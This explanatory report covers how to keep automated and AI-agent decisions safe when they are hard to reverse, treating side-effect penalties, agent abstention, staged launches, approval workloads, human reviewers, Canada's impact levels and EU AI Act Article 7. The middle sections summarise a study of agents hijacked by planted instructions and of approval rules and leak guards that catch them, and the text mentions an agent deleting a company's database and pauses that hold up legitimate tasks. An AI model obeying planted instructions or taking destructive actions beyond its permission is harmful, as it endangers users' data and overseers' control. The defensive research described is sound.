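Imagine a room with two vases, each intact or broken, which gives four possible states. An agent that leaves both intact can still reach all four. If it breaks one, it can reach only two, so the penalty d, the fraction of states it can no longer reach, is 0.5. If it breaks the other as well, it can reach only one, and d rises to 0.75. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the starting state, would reach its maximum when the first vase broke and give the agent no reason to spare the second.

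The baseline, meaning the state the agent compares the present with, must be chosen carefully. If the baseline were the starting state, the agent would have a reason to prevent changes that people make, such as eating their lunch. If it were a world where the agent had never acted, the agent could collect a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

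The method was tested in small grid worlds, where a computer can list every state. A company's database has far too many states for that. The basic formula also gives every state the same weight, so losing the ability to bring back a typing error after it has been corrected counts as much as losing the only copy of a customer's record.

### Agents that decline to act

A simpler approach is to have the system abstain when it isn't sure enough. For a classifier, this means refusing to answer low-confidence cases, which leaves more work for people but makes the remaining answers more accurate. An agent has to decide whether to abstain before each action, and by then it may have already taken several steps based on an earlier guess.

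*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes three situations in which an agent should pause. First, the instruction may lack information the tool requires. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent needs to know which Sarah, how much and why. Second, the agent may be unable to confirm the current state, for example because a web page didn't show whether a payment went through. It should then make one limited check and hand over to a person if that fails. Third, the user may not have approved a high-impact step. The organisation should decide in advance which steps count as high-impact, because a model can misjudge this from the wording of a request.

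In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, enforcing such pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and usability on authorised tasks was 75% to 92%. Suppose usability means the share of authorised tasks that go ahead, and that 100 of a company's 10,000 daily tasks are hazardous. The company would then block about 90 hazardous tasks and let about ten through, while holding up about 800 to 2,500 legitimate ones. The company could adjust this trade-off, and would want a stricter setting for deleting accounts than for editing notes.

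Most tests give agents little incentive to pause. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that AgentBench, a well-known set of agent tasks, scores an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number the same as one that looks it up. They also cite a finding that graders of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card. Such a grader sets L to zero in the threshold formula, which makes the threshold zero, so the best strategy is always to act.

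### Saved copies, small launches and suspended enforcement

The other way to make a decision safer is to reduce L. An agent can do this by saving the old state before it acts, provided the other requirements for restoration are met. In Waghmare and Sufi's design, the software must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts, and if saving fails, the action keeps its original, stricter class. Saving a copy of a private file also doesn't justify a less strict class for a payment or disclosure made in the same step.

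Launching a system in stages limits how many people an undiscovered error can affect. If a new system wrongly stops 5% of payments, starting with 1,000 of 100,000 claimants harms 50 people instead of 5,000. But a stage has to be large enough for the error to appear. Doctors review the first 250 patients in Utah's prescription pilot. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78% chance that none of those 250 patients had one. The stage also has to last long enough for harm to develop, although a holdout group can reveal some slower harm later.

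An agency can also suspend enforcement until it has decided any appeal. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended this for disputed debts. A person who appeals a wrong decision still loses some time and has to worry about the outcome, but they keep their money until someone has looked at the evidence. Some people who do owe money will appeal just to delay paying, and the agency may never recover the debt.

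The larger weakness is that an appeal protects only those who make one. Suppose the agency flags 1,000 claims, of which 100 are genuine, and 40 of those 100 claimants appeal. The other 60 lose their payments, just as they would without the rule. This assumption is plausible because about 60% of recipients in the Robodebt pilots never replied. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works better here because it applies whether or not the customer objects, though the customer still has to notice in time.

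### The burden of approvals

Asking a person before every risky action soon produces many questions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recordings of agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counted how often different rules would have triggered a request for approval. In 1,209 runs, nobody attacked the agent. The other runs contained planted instructions meant to hijack it, and in 29 of those the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action.

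| When the system asks | Approvals in 1,209 harmless runs | Per run | Attack actions caught, of 29 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Before any action that isn't just reading | 1,895 | 1.57 | 18 |
| By reversibility, with a guard against leaks | 1,904 | 1.57 | 29 |

Once the agent has read data, the guard treats sending anything outside as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. It caught 11 more attacks than the simple rule while requiring only nine more approvals. It caught those 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so its perfect score shouldn't be taken as a general success rate.

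The 1,904 approvals covered more than one in five of the agents' actions. A company whose agents did 10,000 similar tasks a day would have to answer about 15,700 questions. At 30 seconds each, that would take 131 hours a day. Asking only about high-severity actions would cut that work by 43% but miss 20 of the 29 attacks. Saving copies of private files first removed only one approval from the harmless runs, because few actions in these tasks qualified.

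These counts come from recordings, so nobody answered the questions, and a refusal might have changed the rest of a run. Other kinds of work could need more or fewer approvals. But Waghmare and Sufi had hypothesised that their system would reduce the number of approvals, and it didn't.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

The fraud example assumed a perfect check. Suppose instead that a reviewer costs 10, passes every correct flag and catches a share r of the wrong ones. The review is then worth

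0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × (1 − r) × 500 − 10 = 30 + 50r.

Acting without a review is worth 40 per case. Adding a reviewer who catches fewer than one in five wrong flags lowers that value, and a reviewer who catches none (r = 0) lowers it by 10, the cost of the review.

Some reviews come close to that. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, examined employers that used automated recruitment tools, such as software that scores how well a candidate fits a job. Most employers believed the tools only supported decisions made by their staff, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated that in practice the tools were making the decisions alone.

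Other reviewers have caught many errors, including the UK tax officials who checked payroll records in the Child Benefit pilot and the Services Australia staff who investigated failures reported in the Penalty Zone. Both groups could check evidence other than the original accusation, unlike the staff who ran the manual version of Robodebt. These are only a few very different programmes, but they suggest that a reviewer's access to independent evidence matters more than simply having a reviewer.

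Reviewers can also be wrong when they disagree with the machine. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Such reviewers may reverse correct decisions as well as wrong ones, which the calculation above leaves out.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn policymakers against responding to an algorithm's weaknesses simply by adding a person. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person and an algorithm together can have problems that neither has alone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* that adding a human is not enough. In a later checklist (EDPS, 2026), the regulator asks for stricter and more fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is higher.

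Canada's immigration department has tried to keep officers from deferring to its visa triage system by hiding the system's reasoning from them. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), the department's assessment of the system states that officers will not know the rules it uses or receive its analysis. This prevents officers from copying the system's reasoning, but it also prevents them from finding mistakes in it.

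### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires federal departments to assess each automated decision system before using it, and the result determines whether a person must make the final decision. The percentages below come from the May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| Level | Typical effects | Share of the maximum risk score | Must a person make the final decision? |
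|---|---|---:|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | 0–25% | No |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | 26–50% | No |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | Yes |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | Yes |

The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025. The 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the requirement that a person make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and added that people should review the system's output for accuracy and be able to override it. Button, a consultancy that helps departments comply, says human intervention is mandatory from Level III under the amended directive.

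However, the level depends on a total score, and reversibility is only one part of it. The questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, of which at most 52 come from questions about impact, including reversibility and duration. A system that scored all 52 and no other points would have 31% of the maximum and land in Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. Any real system would score some points on the other questions, but an irreversible effect doesn't by itself put a system in the upper levels.

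Two scoring rules can lower the result further. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation, such as consulting people and keeping audit trails, gets 15% off its risk score. A raw score of 90 is in Level III, but the deduction reduces it to 76.5, which is in Level II. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question is instructed to choose the option with the lowest score. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible, which is much safer when nobody has investigated the effect.

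Departments assess their own systems, and Button notes that there is no independent enforcement. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions and covers software that estimates the probability of fraud. The Government of Canada excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, national security systems, and systems from before April 2020 that have not changed significantly since. According to Button, systems developed or bought before the amendment had until 24 June 2026 to comply with it. The version in force before the amendment also required departments to offer any available way to challenge a decision, but did not require them to delay enforcing the decision during a challenge.

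Canada still has no general AI law to fill these gaps, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). Bill C-36, a privacy bill introduced in June 2026, would impose some duties on users of automated decision-making.

### Article 7 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on AI systems for certain high-risk uses, listed in Annex III. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add uses that pose at least as much risk as those already on the list. Under Article 7(2)(i), it must consider how easily someone can correct or reverse the system's outcomes. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

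This rules out the argument that a wrongful refusal of benefits is easy to reverse because the agency can always pay later. Another criterion is whether existing law gives people effective redress other than claims for damages, so the possibility of suing for compensation doesn't count as a reason to keep a use off the list.

The drawback of such a firm rule is that it doesn't distinguish between harms. A wrongful detention that lasts an hour and a fatal medical error both count as not easily reversible. Reversibility is also only one of the article's eleven criteria, and the article doesn't weight them. None of the criteria covers whether one error makes further errors more likely.

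Article 7 of the EU AI Act governs how the Commission can change the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. It doesn't require a hospital or a bank to wait before making an irreversible decision. Annex III covers eight areas, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, and the Commission can add uses only within them. An AI agent that deletes a car rental company's database would probably fall outside all of them, even if the loss were permanent. The high-risk rules apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028.

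These high-risk rules also cover only AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. Robodebt's income averaging followed a fixed rule that officials had chosen. It would count as an automated decision system under Canada's directive, but probably not as an AI system under the EU's definition.
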